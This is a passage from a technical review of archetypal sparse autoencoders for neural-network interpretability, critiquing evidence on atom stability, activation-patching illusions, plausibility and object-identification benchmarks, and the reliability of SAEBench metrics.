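| Relaxed archetypal SAE | Atoms must be close to averages of centroids | Similarity 0.542 to 0.927 on DINOv2, probably with a shared start | Yes in this test, with an OOD score of 0.060 |
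| Shared centroid start | Only the starting atoms | Distance 0.433 to 0.068 on DINOv2 | At the start; nobody has reported the final distance |
| L1 penalty instead of TopK | The sum of the code | Unstable atoms 9.8% to 0.3% on GPT-2 | Somewhat; OOD score 0.451 against 0.551 on DINOv2 |
| Pooling atoms from several runs | Only the starting atoms, which several runs found | Fewer unstable atoms on GPT-2 | Not by design |
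| AbsTopK | The number of active atoms, with either sign | Similarity 0.813 to 0.873 on Pythia-160m | No |
| iSAE | The same, plus the angles between atoms | Similarity 0.813 to 0.858 on Pythia-160m | No |
| Aligned training | The inner product of each atom and its encoder direction | Smaller distance on Gemma-2-2B, shown as a graph | No |
| Weight regularisation | The size of the encoder weights | Shared live atoms from under 2% to about 35% on Pythia-70m | No |

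## Are atoms near the data better features?

Anchored atoms could be useful even if a shared starting point explains all of their stability. An auditor wants an atom to match something the network represents, and preferably something it uses to compute its output. Fel and colleagues argue that atoms far from the data are less likely to do this. They report two benchmarks on which archetypal SAEs mostly beat ordinary ones, often by a wide margin. The larger gaps are probably not noise, but both benchmarks favour atoms that are averages of activations.

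### Dormant directions

An atom that points in a direction unrelated to the data may not engage any mechanism in the network. For this concern, Fel and colleagues cite *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which examines activation patching. In this technique, researchers copy part of an activation from one input into the network's run on another. If copying the part along some direction changes the output to match that of the first input, they often conclude that the network stores the relevant information along that direction.

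Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network for which this conclusion is wrong. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second, which is $x$ again. The first value is causally disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant. Changing it would change the output, but it is zero for every input, so the output comes entirely from the third.

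Patching from an input of 5 into a run on 1, along the direction halfway between the first two values, gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The first value differs between the two inputs, and the patch spreads this difference over both values. The output is 5, as it would be if the direction carried the signal.

They found a similar case in GPT-2, using sentences in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives something to Mary. The model has to predict "Mary". They used gradient descent to search the hidden layer of one feedforward block for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. Patching along the resulting direction removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, while patching the whole hidden layer removed none of it. When they dropped the part of the direction that later layers can't read, the effect fell to 13.5%.

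In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so even a direction that describes the computation faithfully will often include some of this variation. They also call the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch flipped the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain why patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer containing it.

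Their counterexample from the tiny network is less convincing because they didn't rescale a shortened vector to length one, as patching requires. They remove the unreadable part of the third value's direction and find that patching from 5 into 1 with the remaining vector gives only 1.8, so the direction that carries the signal would fail the test. With the vector rescaled, patching gives 5. They claim that rescaling would strengthen their case. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, so this network is too small to settle the dispute.

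Neither paper is about SAE atoms. Both concern interventions on subspaces, and Makelov and colleagues chose theirs for its effect on the output, whereas an SAE chooses its atoms to reconstruct activations. The tiny network can still show how distance from the data relates to causal role:

| Direction | OOD score | Output after patching 5 into 1 | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 0 | 5 | matches the activations |
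| (0, 0, 1) | 0.29 | 5 | carries the signal |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.29 | 1 | disconnected |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.50 | 5 | half disconnected, half dormant |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 | dormant |

This partly supports Fel and colleagues. The dormant direction is as far from the data as possible, and patching along the activations' own direction only produces states that the network reaches anyway. But the direction that carries the signal and the disconnected one have the same score, so distance can't distinguish them. An atom built from activations also includes any part of them that later layers ignore.

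The risk is also different from the one Fel and colleagues describe. They worry that an off-data atom will do nothing when someone probes it, while Makelov and colleagues found a direction that had an effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. An SAE could have this problem if two atoms have opposite dormant parts and always fire in proportions that make these parts cancel. The reconstruction would look normal, but removing one atom would leave the other's dormant part uncancelled. Ordinary SAEs on DINOv2 have a lot of cancellation, so this is worth testing.

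### Matching a classifier's weights

Fel and colleagues' plausibility benchmark compares atoms with directions that a network certainly uses. The final layer of an image classifier has a weight vector $v_i$ for each class, and the score for a class is the inner product of this vector with the activation. The benchmark finds the best-aligned atom for each of the $c$ classes and averages the results:

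$$p_i = \max_j \,(D_j \cdot v_i), \qquad \text{Plausibility} = \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_c}{c}$$

For vectors of length one, this is 1 if every class vector has an atom pointing in the same direction. Fel and colleagues tested three models at seven dictionary sizes, from 512 to 32,000 atoms. DINOv2 is not among them, presumably because it has no classification layer of its own.

| Model | SAE | 512 atoms | 4,000 atoms | 32,000 atoms |
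|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | TopK | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| ConvNeXt | A-SAE | 0.217 | 0.389 | 0.400 |
| ConvNeXt | RA-SAE, $\delta = 0.1$ | 0.127 | 0.268 | 0.385 |
| ConvNeXt | RA-SAE, $\delta = 1$ | 0.117 | 0.312 | 0.558 |
| ResNet50 | TopK | 0.230 | 0.320 | 0.313 |
| ResNet50 | A-SAE | 0.592 | 0.601 | 0.613 |
| ResNet50 | RA-SAE, $\delta = 1$ | 0.615 | 0.619 | 0.621 |
| ViT | TopK | 0.132 | 0.227 | 0.294 |
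| ViT | A-SAE | 0.208 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| ViT | RA-SAE, $\delta = 1$ | 0.150 | 0.362 | 0.501 |

The ordinary SAE does badly on ConvNeXt. Its score of 0.168 isn't far above chance, since random atoms in 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.07 with a dictionary of 512 and 0.09 with one of 32,000. Having sixty times as many atoms doesn't improve the SAE's score. The strict A-SAE beats the TopK SAE in every comparison.

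Keeping atoms closer to the data doesn't consistently make them more plausible. With 32,000 atoms, the loosest constraint scores best on all three models, though on ConvNeXt it scores worst with 512. Loosening the constraint doesn't steadily improve the score either, since $\delta = 0.1$ scores below both the strict version and $\delta = 1$ at 32,000 atoms.

The starting point could explain part of this. If Fel and colleagues used 32,000 centroids here, as in their main experiments, a dictionary of 32,000 atoms starts with every centroid, while a dictionary of 512 starts with only the first 512. A loose constraint lets training improve on a large set of good candidates. With few atoms, the same freedom may let training move them towards directions that help reconstruction more than they help match a class. The important missing controls are again the score of the centroids before training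 and the score of a free TopK SAE that starts from them.

Centroids are likely to score well because of how classifiers learn. A standard training step adds activations from images of a class to that class's weight vector and subtracts activations from other images, so the weight vector for "rabbit" comes to resemble the average rabbit activation minus an average of the others. The subtraction can move the vector outside the hull of uncentred data, which might also be why a looser constraint helps. However, $\delta = 1$ can turn a standardised ConvNeXt activation of typical length by only about 1.3 degrees, so this explanation works only if the atoms are much shorter or the activations are on a smaller scale.

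A more basic problem is that a class vector may combine several features. Suppose the rabbit vector is the sum of nine equally strong, perpendicular features, such as ears, paws and fur. A correct atom for any one of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/3 with the vector, while an atom that merges all nine has a similarity of 1. Fel and colleagues praise their dictionary for separating a rabbit's ears, face and paws, but this benchmark penalises that kind of separation.

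The benchmark score also depends on at most one atom per class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least 31,000 of the 32,000 atoms could be meaningless without lowering the score.

### One atom per object type

Fel and colleagues call their second benchmark soft identifiability. It uses images whose contents they know. They generated pictures of objects, such as different gems, and arranged four distinct ones in each collage. Each of the twelve datasets has 9 to 20 types of object and 4,000 collages, half for training and half for testing. A vision model turns each collage into one pooled activation, and the SAE gets exactly as many atoms as there are types of object.

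For each type $j$, the benchmark picks the atom $i$ and the threshold $\lambda$ that best predict whether the object is present:

$$\text{Accuracy}_j = \max_{\lambda,\, i} \; P\big((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big)$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 if the object is in the collage and 0 otherwise. The results are averages over types and datasets.

| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet50 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.763 |
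| k-means | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| TopK SAE | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| RA-SAE | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| A-SAE | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |

Most objects are absent from most collages, so an accuracy of 0.81 is less impressive than it sounds. With $c$ types and four distinct objects per collage, always predicting that an object is absent is correct with probability $1 - 4/c$, which is 0.56 for 9 types and 0.80 for 20. An atom whose threshold is so high that it never fires gets this score, so the lowest scores in the benchmark show roughly where the floor is. On several datasets, convex NMF scores almost exactly 0.765, the floor for 17 types.

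The average floor is therefore probably about 0.75. The A-SAE's advantage is larger when measured from that floor than it is in the raw scores. On DINOv2, the TopK SAE achieves a quarter of the possible improvement over the floor, and the A-SAE achieves about four fifths.

But these collages suit archetypal atoms unusually well. Suppose the pooled activation of a collage is simply the average of four object vectors, and every set of four is equally common. Let $o_i$ be the vector for object $i$ and $\bar{o}$ the mean over all objects. The average activation of the collages containing object $i$, minus the overall mean, is then

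$$\frac{c-4}{4(c-1)}\,(o_i - \bar{o})$$

The other three objects average out, and the remainder points exactly along the difference between this object and the rest. So every correct atom here is an average of data points. Features that always occur together don't average out like this, and a correct atom for one of them can lie far from every activation.

The benchmark also sets the dictionary to the right size, which is difficult for real users to do. With only 2,000 training collages, an SAE that starts from data points may have a considerable head start over one that starts from random directions.

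Convex NMF counts against the claim that the hull itself produces the gain. Its atoms are also weighted averages of data points, yet it barely exceeds the floor and does worse than a TopK SAE with free atoms. Perhaps Fel and colleagues' version trained poorly, or the SAE's encoder matters more than where the atoms lie. The accuracy formula uses only the codes, and Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random, frozen atoms can do fairly well on probing, so a high score here is only indirect evidence about the atoms.

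### Archetypal dictionaries in use

*Into the Rabbit Hull*, the largest application so far, ranks archetypal atoms by how much each contributes on average to the output of linear classifiers and predictors that take DINOv2's activations as input. Classification uses many more atoms than segmentation or depth estimation does. The 50 most important atoms for segmentation all fire along the edges of objects.

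For several animal classes, one of the three most important atoms fires almost everywhere *except* on the animal. When Fel and colleagues masked the animal, the atom stopped firing in the rest of the image too, so it doesn't simply detect background. They also edited images to remove particular depth cues, such as shadows, and found that the atoms important for depth fall into three groups: perspective lines, shadows, and changes in fine texture. Hundreds of other atoms respond to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur, and fire only on DINOv2's register tokens, which don't correspond to any image patch.

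An archetypal dictionary can produce atoms that people find informative, and masking is a good check of what an atom responds to. Masking doesn't show that DINOv2 itself uses the atom, and neither does the importance ranking, which comes from predictors that researchers attached to the model. These analyses use only the archetypal dictionary, so an ordinary SAE might have found the same edge and shadow detectors.

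The original archetypal paper compares the top five atoms of a relaxed archetypal SAE and a TopK SAE for the class "rabbit". The relaxed archetypal SAE's atoms separate ears, body, face and paws more clearly. That SAE also learned an atom that fires on barbers but not on their customers. These are selected examples, so they don't show how the thousands of other atoms compare.

There is even less evidence for language models. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, and their result is unfavourable to the archetypal SAE, which merged whole families of related words on Pythia. Their heuristic also implies that the problem should shrink as families grow. With two children active, the merging threshold drops by 25% in a family of eight but only 2.5% in a family of eighty. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of archetypal and ordinary SAEs on steering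 or on a standard set of probing tasks.

### How much SAE benchmarks can show

Such a comparison would need a reliable benchmark, but several popular ones are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six metrics from SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for language-model SAEs. He first ran each metric five times on one fixed SAE with different random seeds. Because the SAE stayed the same, any variation in the scores is noise in the metric. This noise sets the smallest difference between two single scores that a researcher should take seriously.

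| Metric | What it tests | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 atoms | predicting labels from a few code entries, on 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentangle | changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 atom | the same kind of prediction as sae-probes, on 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 atoms | removing a classifier's bias by deleting atoms | 0.174 | 0.031 |
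| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 atoms | damaging one classifier but not related ones | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A low-noise metric can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also tracked the scores during training. With 500 atoms deleted, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would mean that untrained SAEs are better. SCR fell for two of four SAEs even at its usual setting of 10 atoms. He concludes that researchers shouldn't use either metric. This affects published claims such as that of *AbsTopK* (2025), which presents its marked improvement on SCR as evidence that codes with both signs make steering more reliable.

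The better metrics have limits too. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measurements differed enough to distinguish the variants confidently, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed. When he compared very different SAEs, the metrics' rankings correlated moderately, at 0.44 on average, but for similar SAEs the correlation was 0.08.

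Chanin didn't examine Fel and colleagues' benchmarks, but his tests help interpret them. The gap between the A-SAE and the TopK SAE is 0.13 for object types on DINOv2, and a gap appears on all four models, so it is unlikely to be noise. The 0.003 difference between the strict and relaxed versions probably means nothing. Scoring the dictionaries throughout training would be more informative. If the centroids already scored 0.4 for plausibility before training, the score would reflect k-means more than anything the archetypal SAE learned.

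Sae-probes is the most reliable metric in the audit, but it wouldn't settle whether anchored *atoms* are better, because it too depends only on the codes. RAVEL is more relevant, since it edits activations using the atoms themselves.

Synthetic data allow a more direct test because an SAE's atoms can be compared with the true directions. Chanin generated activations from 16,384 known directions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child fires only when its parent does. A child's own direction can then lie outside the hull of uncentred data, where anchored atoms should match it less well. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations, but none was archetypal. Adding archetypal SAEs, along with free SAEs that start from the same centroids, would show whether anchoring finds better features or only ones that are easier to reproduce.
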